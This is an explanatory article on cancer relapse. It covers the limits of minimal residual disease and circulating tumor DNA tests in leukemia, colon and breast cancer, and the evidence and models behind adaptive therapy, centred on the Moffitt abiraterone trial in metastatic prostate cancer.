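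These comparisons do not show that patients would have lived longer without temozolomide. They start at the recurrence, so they leave out any time the drug added before then, and hypermutation is most common in the tumors that respond best to the drug. In glioblastoma, a randomized trial published in 2005 found that adding temozolomide to radiation lengthened survival. Withholding it from glioblastoma patients to avoid an uncommon complication would probably do more harm than good. The case for caution is stronger in slow-growing gliomas, where patients may live for many years and hypermutation is more frequent. When Johnson and colleagues published their results in 2014, nobody knew whether temozolomide extended survival in slow-growing astrocytomas.

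Doctors may have options between giving temozolomide and withholding it altogether. Once a glioma has lost mismatch repair, more temozolomide will do little except add mutations, so doctors could use a new biopsy at recurrence to decide when to stop. Touat and colleagues found that glioma cells without mismatch repair were still sensitive to lomustine, an older drug that links the two strands of DNA. They suggest giving both drugs from the start, which might kill these cells before they multiply. An experimental drug, KL-50, also works without mismatch repair. *Mismatch repair deficiency drives malignant progression and alters the tumor immune microenvironment*, a study of glioblastoma models, found that KL-50 was effective against such tumors.

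## Relapse from cancer that no test could find

A cancer that returns after successful treatment grows from cells that survived, but tests at the end of treatment often find no trace of them. Millions of cancer cells can remain even when a very sensitive test is negative.

### What a negative test can miss

Doctors first judged remission in leukemia by looking at bone marrow through a microscope. *Current Strategies for the Detection of Minimal Residual Disease* puts the old cutoff at 5 percent blasts, the immature cells that make up the leukemia. Newer methods identify leukemia cells by their surface proteins (flow cytometry) or by their DNA or RNA. According to *Early detection and better outcomes*, these methods can find one leukemia cell among 10,000 to 1,000,000 normal cells.

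The table converts these limits into numbers of cells, assuming that the marrow contains a trillion (10¹²) cells and that the leukemia is spread evenly among them.

| Detection limit | Leukemia cells that could remain | Doublings to reach a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 50 billion | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 20 |

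The limit also depends on sample size. If one marrow cell in a million is leukemic and the laboratory examines a million cells, it will find one on average. By the Poisson distribution, the chance of finding none is e^−1, or 37 percent. Examining three million cells reduces that chance to 5 percent. But if only 100,000 leukemia cells remain in the whole marrow, a sample of a million cells will miss them nine times out of ten.

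Blood tests for solid tumors have similar limits. Bozic and Nowak's figure for colorectal cancer was one mutant DNA fragment per milliliter of serum for every 44 million mutant cells in the body. Suppose a laboratory looks for one mutation in 10 milliliters of serum and detects every mutant fragment in the sample. If 10 million cancer cells remained, the sample would contain 2.3 fragments on average, and the test would miss the cancer about 10 percent of the time. If one million remained, it would miss the cancer about 80 percent of the time.

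### Childhood leukemia after the first weeks

Induction, the first phase of treatment for acute lymphoblastic leukemia, is meant to bring about remission. *Minimal Residual Disease in Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (Contreras Yametti, Ostrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to two thirds of children still have detectable leukemia after this phase, depending on the type of leukemia and the test. These children are more likely to relapse. *Go with the Flow* reports that residual disease predicts relapse at any age and in every immunophenotype (the set of surface proteins doctors use to classify the leukemia).

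The amount of residual leukemia matters as well as its presence. *False-Positive and False-Negative MRD Results in Children with Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* warns that doctors cannot accurately assess the risk of relapse if they treat the measurement as only positive or negative.

A larger remnant is worse for two reasons. Suppose two children each start with a trillion leukemia cells, and induction leaves 100 million in one and 10 billion in the other. The second child has a hundred times as many cells left to kill, and those cells are harder to kill, since the same drugs achieved two log-kills instead of four. If each later phase worked as well as the first and no cells grew back, the first child would need two more phases to get down to one cell, and the second would need five.

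Most of the treatment is still to come at this stage, so a positive test does not mean that treatment has failed. If two thirds of children test positive and at most a fifth relapse, then at least 70 percent of those who test positive never relapse.

### Stopping imatinib

In chronic myeloid leukemia, the Philadelphia chromosome joins two genes, BCR and ABL1, and the leukemia cells make RNA copies of the fused gene. Doctors follow the disease by measuring this RNA in the blood. The drug imatinib can reduce the RNA to undetectable levels, but patients normally kept taking it because nobody knew what would happen if they stopped.

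The French STIM trial took 100 patients off imatinib. *Killer immunoglobulin‐like receptor genotypes and chronic myeloid leukemia outcomes after imatinib cessation* reports that these patients had taken the drug for at least three years and had no detectable BCR-ABL RNA for two years, in at least five tests. The tests could detect a drop in this RNA of more than 4.5 logs, to about one part in 32,000 of a standard starting level. If that starting level corresponds to a trillion leukemia cells, up to 32 million could have remained undetected.

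*Dose optimization strategy of the tyrosine kinase inhibitors imatinib, dasatinib, and nilotinib* reports that 43 percent of the patients were free of relapse after six months and 38 percent after five years, so about 60 percent relapsed, nearly all of them in the first six months. *Deep molecular responses for treatment‐free remission in chronic myeloid leukemia* reports that 22 of 40 patients relapsed in TWISTER, an Australian trial with a similar design.

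Frequent testing caught these relapses as rises in RNA, before patients became ill. *Treatment-Free Remission in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* reports that the RNA became undetectable again in 55 of the 57 patients who resumed treatment in STIM, after a median of four months. None of the 55 developed more advanced disease or a mutation in the part of ABL1 that imatinib blocks. Their leukemia cells had survived years of imatinib without becoming resistant to it.

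The long remissions are harder to explain, but the timing of the relapses gives a clue. In one trial cited by *Treatment Cessation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*, BCR-ABL RNA doubled about every 52 days in patients whose leukemia had not been resistant to imatinib. At that rate, leukemia cells multiply about elevenfold in six months, so a patient who relapsed within six months probably had at least three million cells when treatment ended. A single cell would take about three and a half years to reach the test's limit of 32 million. If patients had been left with anywhere between one cell and that limit, and all the cells grew steadily, relapses should have been spread over three and a half years. Yet *Molecular status 36 months after TKI discontinuation in CML is highly predictive* reports none in STIM after the first two years. Most patients in long remission therefore probably had no cells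 left that could regrow the leukemia, or had cells that were not multiplying.

With longer follow-up, some patients had low levels of BCR-ABL RNA that never rose further, which is direct evidence of leukemia cells that do not multiply. Doctors had seen the same after bone marrow transplants. *Imatinib in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* uses the term "operational cure" for patients who stay well even though some leukemia cells remain. The immune system may be holding these cells back, or the cells may lack the ability to keep dividing.

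Such a remission can still end. In a later trial, A-STIM, which counted a relapse only when the RNA rose above 0.1 percent of the standard level, 64 percent of patients were still in remission after two years. In a longer follow-up, 6 of the 62 patients in remission at three years relapsed between 3.5 and 6.4 years after stopping treatment.

A patient's history also affects how well an excellent test result predicts lasting remission. *Treatment Cessation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* reports on patients who had switched from imatinib to a related drug, dasatinib, and later stopped treatment. Three years after stopping, only 8 percent of those who had switched because of resistance were in remission, compared with 50 to 56 percent of those who had switched because of side effects or by choice.

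### Blood tests after colon cancer surgery

Stage II colon cancer has grown deep into the bowel wall or through it but has not reached the lymph nodes. Surgery alone cures more than 80 percent of patients, and doctors have trouble telling who needs chemotherapy afterwards. Tie, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Circulating Tumor DNA Analysis Guiding Adjuvant Therapy in Stage II Colon Cancer*, tested whether a blood test could help them decide. The trial, called DYNAMIC, randomly assigned 455 patients to two groups:

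- In the guided group (302 patients), a laboratory identified mutations in the removed tumor and looked for them in blood taken four and seven weeks after surgery. Patients received chemotherapy if either sample was positive and none if both were negative.
- In the standard group (153 patients), doctors decided as usual, from features such as how far the tumor had grown.

In the guided group, 15 percent of patients received chemotherapy, compared with 28 percent in the standard group. After two years, 93.5 percent of the guided group and 92.4 percent of the standard group were alive without a recurrence. The team had decided in advance to accept guided treatment if the data ruled out a result more than 8.5 percentage points worse than that of standard treatment. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.1 points worse to 6.2 points better, so guided treatment met this criterion.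 WEHI's *Five-year data supports liquid biopsies to guide colon cancer treatment* (2025) gives nearly equal figures after five years, 88 and 87 percent.

DYNAMIC-III applied the method to stage III cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes and is usually treated with chemotherapy after surgery. It enrolled 1,002 patients and tested their blood five to six weeks after surgery. In the guided group, doctors gave less chemotherapy than they had planned if the result was negative and more if it was positive. Doctors treating the standard group did not see the result. The table shows how many patients were alive without a recurrence.

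| Patients | Change in guided group | Guided | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMIC, all patients, at 2 years | Chemotherapy only after a positive test | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| DYNAMIC-III, negative test, at 3 years | Less chemotherapy | 85.3% | 88.1% |
| DYNAMIC-III, positive test, at 2 years | More chemotherapy | 52% | 61% |

Tie, Wang and colleagues, in *ctDNA-guided adjuvant chemotherapy de-escalation in stage III colon cancer*, report on the 702 patients with a negative test. Guided treatment cut the use of oxaliplatin, a drug that can cause lasting numbness, from 88.6 to 34.8 percent, and fewer patients had severe side effects. But the loss in recurrence-free survival could plausibly have been as large as 8.0 percentage points, just over the team's limit of 7.5. The trial therefore failed to show that the loss was within that limit, although the true loss may be small. For patients with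 less advanced stage III tumors, the loss could plausibly have been as large as 7.2 points.

More chemotherapy did not help the 259 patients with a positive test. CancerNetwork's *ctDNA-Informed Treatment Doesn’t Impact RFS in Stage III Colon Cancer* reports a hazard ratio of 1.11 for recurrence or death, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.48. Tumor DNA disappeared from the blood in 60 percent of patients on three drugs and 62 percent of those on two.

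The amount of tumor DNA predicted who would relapse. The second column below uses Bozic and Nowak's figure to convert that amount into an estimated number of cells. These estimates are rough because tumors differ in how much DNA they release.

| Mutant fragments per milliliter | Approximate cells remaining | Free of recurrence after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.06 | Under 2.6 million | 78% |
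| 0.06–0.17 | 2.6–7.5 million | 63% |
| 0.18–1.31 | 8–58 million | 36% |
| More than 1.31 | Over 58 million | 22% |

### Acting on an early signal

DYNAMIC-III shows that a test can predict relapse well without helping doctors prevent it. The SERENA-6 trial had a better result with a more specific signal, mutations in ESR1, the gene for the estrogen receptor. Its patients had advanced breast cancer that depended on estrogen, and they were taking an aromatase inhibitor, which stops the body from making estrogen, and a CDK4/6 inhibitor, which blocks enzymes that drive cell division. ESR1 mutations can keep the receptor active without estrogen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) reports them in fewer than 5 percent of patients when metastatic disease is diagnosed and in nearly 40 percent after the cancer has worsened on an aromatase inhibitor.

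The trial team tested patients' blood every two to three months. *Post-CDK4/6 Inhibitor Therapeutic Approaches in Hormone Receptor-Positive, HER2-Negative Metastatic Breast Cancer* reports that 548 of 3,256 patients developed an ESR1 mutation. The team randomly assigned 315 of them, whose scans showed no progression, either to continue their treatment or to replace the aromatase inhibitor with camizestrant, which acts on the receptor itself. The median time to progression or death was 16.0 months for patients who switched and 9.2 months for those who did not, according to Wahner (2026), in *FDA Approves Camizestrant Plus a CDK4/6 Inhibitor*. The hazard ratio was 0.44 (0.31–0.60). An earlier trial, PADA-1, had switched patients to fulvestrant when the same kind of mutation appeared in their blood. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary ctDNA-Guided Therapy Adaptation in ESR1-Mutated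 Advanced Breast Cancer*, give medians of 11.9 months with the switch and 5.7 without it.

Neither result proves that switching early is better than switching later. Barreto (2025), in *Assessing the clinical readiness of the SERENA-6 strategy*, objects that the comparison group stayed on a drug their tumors were already known to resist. A direct test would give both groups camizestrant, one at the first sign of the mutation and the other when scans showed progression. With longer follow-up, the median in the camizestrant group was 16.8 months. Patients who waited 9.2 months and then switched would do equally well if camizestrant controlled their cancer for another 7.6 months.

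The trial also measured time to a second progression, on the next treatment. The median was 25.7 months with the early switch and 19.1 months without it, so patients who switched early kept most of their advantage. The FDA did not accept this measure as support for approval. In April 2026 its advisers voted 6 to 3 that the trial had not established a clinically meaningful benefit. One of them, Stanley Lipkowitz, said he would have voted yes if patients had lived longer (AJMC, 2026). BioSpace's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* notes, however, that the trial was too small to show longer survival reliably. In September the agency granted only accelerated approval, which is provisional and requires further studies, because the benefit of acting before visible progression remained unconfirmed.

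The ALTAIR trial tested extra treatment in colorectal cancer patients who had tumor DNA in their blood but no cancer on scans. In *Post-adjuvant chemotherapy in ctDNA-positive patients with resected colorectal cancer*, Bando, Watanabe and colleagues report assigning 243 such patients to six months of trifluridine/tipiracil, a chemotherapy pill, or a placebo. The median time to recurrence or death was 9.30 months with the drug and 5.55 with placebo, but the hazard ratio was 0.79 (0.60–1.05), so it remained unclear whether the drug had helped. After two years, only 16.9 percent of the treated patients and 14.5 percent of the others were free of recurrence. At best, the drug delayed relapse. It was also weak to begin with, having lengthened median survival in advanced colorectal cancer by less than two months.

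Chemotherapy may help more in stage II disease. The CIRCULATE trial compared it with observation in patients who had a positive blood test after surgery. OncoDaily's *CIRCULATE at ASCO 2026* reports that 35 percent of those assigned to chemotherapy had a recurrence within three years, compared with 62 percent of those under observation. But only 41 patients had tested positive when funding ran out, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.17 to 1.33. Among patients who started chemotherapy, the recurrence rate was 19 percent. Comparing that rate with the observation group's makes chemotherapy look too favorable, because it leaves out some patients who never started treatment after scans revealed metastases, while similar patients still count in the observation group.

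A blood test can also detect tumor DNA too late for doctors to act on it. *Beyond static biomarkers* describes c-TRAK TN, a breast cancer study in which many patients with tumor DNA in their blood already had metastases that scans could detect. It adds that the planned immunotherapy did not suit all of these tumors. Tumor DNA after surgery shows only that some cancer probably remains, whereas an ESR1 mutation shows which drug is failing, and doctors have other drugs that still work against the mutant receptor.

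### Rare cells and cells without the marker

A test can miss cancer cells because there are too few of them or because they lack the marker it looks for. This invented example again assumes a trillion marrow cells:

| Remaining cancer cells | Carry the marker | Expected in a sample of 1 million | Expected in a sample of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | yes | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 billion | no | 0 | 0 |

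A larger sample or a later test can detect the rare cells but not the cells without the marker, even though there are 100,000 times as many of those.

The relapses in STIM came from rare cells that still had the BCR-ABL gene, which is both the marker and the cause of the disease. These cells responded to imatinib again. A leukemia cell could escape the test for BCR-ABL RNA only by making very little of it.

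Tumor DNA in the blood is a less dependable marker. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *DNA Shed by Colon Cancers May Help Oncologists Personalize Postsurgical Treatment* (2025) reports that 95 of the 702 DYNAMIC-III patients with a negative test had a recurrence, mostly in the lungs or the lining of the abdomen, where tumors release less DNA into the blood. If a tumor releases a tenth of the usual amount, ten million cells are as hard to find as one million elsewhere, so the test in the earlier example would miss ten million cells about 80 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. A more sensitive test would help with these tumors, but not if the laboratory had chosen a mutation from one branch of the tumor's family tree and the surviving cells belonged to another. Mutations from the trunk are safer markers because every branch inherits them.

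A test for one resistance mechanism also misses the others. Nearly 40 percent of patients have an ESR1 mutation after their cancer worsens on an aromatase inhibitor. For the other 60 percent or so, a negative ESR1 test is correct but gives no warning that the treatment is failing.

The problem is worse when treatment and test depend on the same marker. A leukemia cell that stops making CD19, the protein that blinatumomab targets, can survive the drug, and a test that counts only cells with CD19 will miss it. Treatment then selects for the cells that the test misses, so the results may keep improving while the leukemia grows. A test for the leukemia's DNA could still find these cells, because they keep their other mutations when they lose the protein.

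## Metastatic prostate cancer and treatment that holds a tumor in check

When doctors cannot kill every cancer cell, killing as many as possible may not be the best plan. In 2009 Robert Gatenby, a radiologist at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, proposed using drugs to keep a tumor at a tolerable size, so that enough drug-sensitive cells would survive to compete with the resistant ones and slow their growth. He called this adaptive therapy because doctors adjust the dosing to the tumor's response.

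The first clinical trial of this approach began at Moffitt in 2015, according to *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues, 2025). The patients had metastatic prostate cancer, which suits the approach because doctors can track it with a simple blood test. Prostate cells release a protein called PSA (prostate-specific antigen), and its level in the blood rises and falls roughly with the number of cancer cells.

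### Competitive release

Doctors usually give a cancer drug at the highest dose the patient can tolerate and continue until the cancer grows again. If some of the cells are fully resistant, they multiply faster once the drug has killed the sensitive cells they competed with, an effect called competitive release. The same happens when a pesticide kills all but the resistant insects in a field.

Gatenby expected a further advantage because sensitive cells should outgrow resistant ones during a break from treatment. A cell that survives by pumping a drug out spends energy on the pumps even when there is no drug. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, compare this with cavefish, which lost their eyes because eyes use resources and are useless in the dark.

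Nobody had measured whether resistance to abiraterone, the drug in the Moffitt trial, puts cells at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. Zhang and colleagues inferred this from most cells being sensitive before treatment. That inference is weak, because resistant cells can also be rare if the mutations seldom occur, as in Bozic and Nowak's model of colorectal cancer.

### A model of two competing populations

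Ecologists describe species that compete for the same resources with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which also work for tumor cells. Let S be the number of sensitive cells, R the number of resistant cells, and K the carrying capacity, the size at which the tumor would stop growing. Both types grow at rate r when there is plenty of room, and the drug kills sensitive cells at rate k:

- Change in S per month = rS(1 − (S + R)/K) − kS
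- Change in R per month = rR(1 − (R + αS)/K)

The term kS applies only while the patient takes the drug. The competition coefficient α measures how much a sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells, compared with how much another resistant cell does. The two effects are equal when α is 1, and the sensitive cell has the larger effect when α is above 1, which is one way resistance can put a cell at a disadvantage.

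In this invented example, K is 10,000 units, and the tumor starts at 7,500 units, of which 1 percent are resistant. The growth rate r is 0.5 per month, the kill rate k is 1 per month, and α is 1, so resistance carries no disadvantage.

At the start, the tumor is at three quarters of its maximum size, so resistant cells grow at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.75), or 12.5 percent per month. Continuous treatment shrinks the tumor to about 860 units in five months, which leaves the resistant cells room to grow at 0.5 × (1 − 0.086), or 46 percent per month. After 13.1 months, the tumor is back at its starting size, and almost every cell is resistant.

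With adaptive dosing, the same patient stops the drug whenever the tumor has shrunk by half and restarts it when the tumor is back at 7,500 units:

| Cycle | Starts in month | Resistant share at start | Months on the drug | Months off the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.5% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 6% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 16% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 17.3 | 46% | 4.2 | none |

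In the fifth cycle, the tumor shrinks by only about a quarter before it starts growing again, and it passes its starting size after 21.5 months. Adaptive dosing delays progression by more than eight months, with 8.6 months of drug instead of 13.1. The sensitive cells only slow the resistant cells down. They never regain their share of the tumor, because both types double during each break.

A doctor who could constantly adjust the dose to hold the tumor at exactly 7,500 units would delay progression even longer, to 35.8 months, because the tumor would always be crowded. This advantage depends on strong crowding. If the same tumor had a carrying capacity of 75,000 units, holding it steady would delay progression for 8.9 months, compared with 9.6 months for continuous treatment.

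A high α changes the outcome. If α is 6, resistant cells decline whenever R + 6S exceeds 10,000, which takes only about 1,700 sensitive cells. The tumor in the example would have at least twice that many even at half its starting size, so the resistant cells would die out and the cycles could continue indefinitely.

### What has to hold

Viossat and Noble (2021) proved a general version of this result in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*. If some cells are fully resistant and grow more slowly when there are more sensitive cells, then no treatment keeps a tumor from exceeding a given size for longer than holding it at that size until the sensitive cells run out. The proof does not require resistant cells to be less fit than sensitive ones in the absence of the drug, but it assumes that doctors can give as high a dose as they need. Real dose limits shorten the benefit.

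They illustrated the result with a model in which growth slows with the logarithm of tumor size. The tumor starts with 10 billion cells, 230,000 of them resistant, and has a carrying capacity of 2 trillion.

| Treatment | Days until the tumor exceeds its starting size | Days until it reaches a lethal size |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable dose throughout | 236 | 463 |
| On-off dosing between half and full starting size | 317 | 547 |
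| Held at starting size | 318 | 568 |
| Allowed to grow sevenfold, then held there | 0 | 767 |

The last row shows that patients in the model live longest when doctors let the tumor grow before holding its size steady, but by the usual measure their cancer progresses at once. Viossat and Noble consider it safer to begin trials by holding the tumor at its starting size, because a large tumor can cause symptoms, spread or acquire more dangerous mutations. Their model leaves these risks out.

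If doctors could kill sensitive cells instantly, a simple formula would give the benefit. Holding the tumor at its starting size N₀ would delay progression x/ln(1 + x) times as long as killing all the sensitive cells at once, where

x = ln(N₀/R₀) / ln(K/N₀)

and R₀ is the initial number of resistant cells. In the example x is 10.68/5.30, or 2.02, and the delay is 1.8 times as long. With 1,000 resistant cells instead of 230,000, it would be 2.2 times as long. Adaptive therapy therefore gains most when resistant cells are rare. If there are none at all, a full dose might cure the patient, as chemotherapy cures most children with acute lymphoblastic leukemia, and holding back would waste that chance. Hansen and Read (2020) describe the choice between attempting a cure and containing resistance as a dilemma for doctors, who usually cannot tell which situation they are in.

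A disadvantage in resistant cells increases the benefit of adaptive therapy only if it specifically weakens them in competition with sensitive cells (a high α). If resistant cells simply grow at half the speed, both strategies last twice as long and the ratio of their durations stays the same. Adaptive therapy can contain a tumor forever only if α is so high that resistant cells decline when sensitive cells surround them.

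Containment can also do worse than a full dose, and is likely to if the two cell types do not compete or if the tumor grows faster as it gets larger. A high dose still harms cells that are only partly resistant, so with such cells, switching to it before the lower dose fails may work better than waiting.

The drug must also cause little resistance itself. Viossat and Noble found that random mutations after the start of treatment made little difference, and *Tumor containment* (2024) extends the mathematics to include them. But Viossat and Noble did not study mutations that the drug causes, such as those from temozolomide in gliomas. Wu and colleagues add that treatment should not push sensitive cells into a drug-tolerant state, unless the cells quickly become sensitive again during breaks in treatment. In the laboratory, ordinary lung cancer persisters regain sensitivity much sooner than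 expanded persisters.

### The Moffitt trial

Once prostate cancer has spread, doctors usually begin with hormone therapy, using drugs or surgery to stop the testicles from making testosterone. The cancer usually shrinks but later grows again, partly because some cancer cells start making testosterone themselves. Abiraterone blocks an enzyme these cells need to make it. Cancer cells that can grow without testosterone are resistant to abiraterone.

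The trial enrolled 17 men between June 2015 and January 2019. Each followed the same steps:

1. Take abiraterone every day, with the steroid prednisone, until PSA falls by more than half. Only men whose PSA fell this far could join.
2. Stop abiraterone but continue the treatment that keeps the testicles from making testosterone.
3. Have a PSA test every four to six weeks and scans every 12 weeks.
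4. Restart abiraterone when PSA returns to its level before the drug, and stop again once it has fallen by half.

For comparison, the team searched Moffitt's records for patients from the same period who had met the same requirements, including the fall in PSA, but had chosen standard continuous dosing. There were 16. Zhang and colleagues report how both groups had fared by January 2022:

| | Adaptive dosing (17 men) | Standard dosing (16 men) |
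|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive | 7 | 0 |
| Still in treatment cycles without progression | 4 | 0 |

The hazard ratio for death was 0.41 (0.20–0.83). Men in the adaptive group were off abiraterone for an average of 46 percent of the time, and the four still in treatment cycles had been in the trial for 53 to 70 months. Soboleva and colleagues cite a small cost study in which adaptive dosing cut the average yearly cost per patient from $146,782 to $79,093, mostly because patients used less of the drug.

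The team then fitted each patient's PSA record to a two-population Lotka–Volterra model in which abiraterone lowers the carrying capacity of sensitive cells by 90 percent instead of killing them at a fixed rate. Before the trial, they had assumed an α of about 2. At that value, breaks in treatment slow the growth of resistant cells but do not reduce their number, so the treatment eventually fails. The best fit to the patients' data was an α of about 6, which could explain why four men were still doing well after more than four years.

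According to the model, the other men had progressed because they had taken the drug for too long. The protocol required scans to confirm that the tumor had responded, so some men stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had fallen by half, until it was below 10 percent of its starting level. In the simulations, this killed so many sensitive cells that the resistant ones took over. Restarting the drug late did little harm in the simulations, and stopping it after PSA fell by 20 percent worked better than stopping after 50 percent.

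The simulations can help design the next trial, but they do not show that resistant cells really disappeared in the long-term survivors. PSA measures the total number of cancer cells, and the team used the model to infer how many of them were resistant. The team also chose α to fit these same patients, so the good fit is not an independent test of the model.

The evidence that resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones is also indirect. Zhang and colleagues estimated that sensitive cells grow by 1.56 percent a day and resistant cells by 0.91 percent. They measured sensitive cells before treatment or during breaks from it, but they measured resistant cells in standard-dosing patients who were still taking abiraterone after their cancer had progressed. The two rates therefore come from different conditions and partly from different men. One long-term survivor supplied 6 of the 34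 estimates for sensitive cells.

### Criticism of the comparison

The team first reported results in 2017, in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, when only 11 men had enrolled. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, argued that those results did not show adaptive dosing to be better. The report omitted several blood measurements that predict how long patients do well on abiraterone, such as hemoglobin and the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, so the adaptive group might have been healthier. The team had also compared its patients with 546 men who had joined an earlier trial before taking abiraterone. That group included men whose PSA never fell by half, so it was likely to do worse. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous dosing until a randomized trial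 had settled the question.

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Mistry*, agreed that both comparison groups were imperfect. They published more patient data, which showed that the adaptive and standard groups at Moffitt had similar PSA levels, sites of metastasis and Gleason scores, which grade how abnormal the cancer looks under a microscope. All of the men had hemoglobin above 10. Doctors had not routinely measured LDH in the standard group, so the team could not compare it. The team had planned a randomized trial to confirm the results, but doctors then began giving abiraterone at an earlier stage of the disease than the first trial had studied.

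Similar averages in such small groups do not rule out important differences. The men had chosen their treatment, and a man who felt well may have been more willing to stop a drug that was working. The 2022 analysis also left out a participant who had not followed the protocol. Reviewers for *eLife* were mostly positive about that analysis, but one noted that the sample was too small to adjust for several patient characteristics at once. Another questioned using a single α for every patient when the model's results depended so heavily on it. Zhang and colleagues replied that α probably does vary between patients, but that measuring it in each one would require new tests.

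The definition of progression may also have favored the adaptive group. If a scan showed growth while a man was off abiraterone, he restarted the drug and could return to the cycles once the tumor shrank. Investigators followed him until his cancer progressed, or his general condition worsened, while he was taking the drug. Men on standard dosing had no breaks, so any growth on a scan counted as progression. Survival does not depend on this definition, and the difference in survival was large. But men who stayed well for longer could also enter trials of newer drugs, which may have increased that difference. The trial shows that adaptive dosing is practical and uses much less of the drug, which justifies a randomized comparison. It cannot show how much of the extra time came from the dosing.

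### Breaks on a fixed schedule

Doctors had already tested treatment breaks in randomized trials, usually without adjusting them to each patient's tumor. *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy*, by West, Kim and colleagues, calls this intermittent therapy and distinguishes it from adaptive therapy, in which the schedule is adjusted as the tumor changes.

A large trial published in 2013 found similar results for intermittent and continuous treatment in prostate cancer that still responded to testosterone suppression. Zhang and colleagues argue that this trial could not have shown a benefit from intermittent treatment. Patients first took eight months of continuous treatment, and only those whose PSA fell below 4 nanograms per milliliter could then take breaks. In the team's simulations, almost no sensitive cells remained by that point to compete with the resistant ones. A trial published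 in 2012 used fixed eight-month intervals, which were also too long in the simulations. This explanation fits the results, but the team worked it out after the results were known.

The results in melanoma are harder to explain. About half of melanomas have a mutation in BRAF, and drugs against BRAF and a related protein, MEK, shrink most of these tumors for a time. *Intermittent BRAF inhibition in advanced BRAF mutated melanoma* describes why researchers expected breaks from treatment to help. Resistant melanoma cells grew poorly without the drug, and in mice with human melanomas, four weeks on the drug followed by two weeks off controlled the tumors for seven months. In mice treated continuously, the tumors became resistant after two months.

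Patients did not benefit in the same way. In the SWOG S1320 trial, *Continuous versus intermittent BRAF and MEK inhibition in patients with BRAF-mutated melanoma* (2020), everyone took dabrafenib and trametinib for eight weeks. Researchers then randomly assigned 206 patients whose cancer had not progressed either to continue or to alternate three weeks off the drugs with five weeks on. *Addressing Drug Resistance in Cancer* summarizes this trial and a smaller one of 70 patients, who took vemurafenib and cobimetinib:

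| Trial | Median time to progression or death, continuous | Median time to progression or death, intermittent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWOG S1320 | 9.0 months | 5.5 months | 0.064 |
| Vemurafenib and cobimetinib | 16.2 months | 6.9 months | 0.079 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two schedules were equally good. Most trials use a significance threshold of 0.05, but S1320 had set its threshold at 0.2, so its result counted as significant. Neither trial found a difference in overall survival, and patients in S1320's intermittent group tended to live longer after progression.

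The melanoma trials show that even if resistant cells do worse without the drug in the laboratory, breaks in treatment are not guaranteed to help patients. Supporters of adaptive therapy can object that the trials scheduled breaks at fixed times, whether a patient's tumor was shrinking or growing, but the schedule that worked in the mouse experiments was fixed too.

The IMPROVE trial in colorectal cancer looks more favorable, but its design does not support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that breaks in treatment extended survival. The ASCO Post's *Intermittent or Continuous Panitumumab Plus FOLFIRI in First-Line Treatment* describes a randomized but noncomparative trial of 137 patients, meaning it was not designed to test whether one group did better than the other. Patients in the intermittent group took eight cycles of panitumumab and chemotherapy, stopped, and restarted when the cancer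 progressed.

The ASCO Post also reported interim figures from 2022, when median progression-free survival on treatment was 17.1 months with breaks and 13.2 months without them. As at Moffitt, growth during a break did not count as failure, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Randomized phase 3 study of intermittent or continuous Panitumumab plus FOLFIRI* describes a larger successor trial, IMPROVE-2, in patients with cancer on the left side of the colon.

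### Mice that benefited and mice that did not

In animal experiments, researchers can adjust treatment to each tumor and still compare groups fairly. Valcz and colleagues summarize several that favored adaptive therapy. In mice with human breast cancer, researchers kept tumors stable by adjusting the dose of the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. Lowering the dose step by step worked better than skipping doses. The two-population models would suggest this result, because the tumor stays crowded when the dose is lowered gradually.

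In 2025 Hockings and colleagues injected mice with a mixture of ovarian cancer cells, 80 percent of them sensitive to the chemotherapy drug carboplatin and 20 percent resistant. Median survival was 11.25 weeks with standard treatment. With adaptive treatment, too few mice had died to calculate a median. The resistant cells were at a disadvantage without the drug, so the experiment tested the effects of competition and that disadvantage together. Standard treatment also had little chance of a cure because so many of the injected cells were resistant.

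A lung cancer experiment gave the opposite result. Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, tested alectinib, a targeted drug that blocks the protein ALK. Several of the researchers had also worked on the Moffitt trial, and they expected adaptive dosing to win. They stopped the drug when a tumor had shrunk by at least a quarter and restarted it when the tumor had regained half of what it had lost. Each group had five mice:

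| Treatment | Average survival |
|---|---|
| None | 52 days |
| Adaptive alectinib | 127 days |
| Continuous alectinib | 221 days |

The team gives two main reasons. In four of the five untreated mice, an exponential curve fitted tumor growth better than one that levels off. The tumors were not yet crowded enough to slow down, so sensitive cells did little to restrain resistant ones. This matches the result for the invented tumor with the large carrying capacity, where holding the tumor steady gained nothing.

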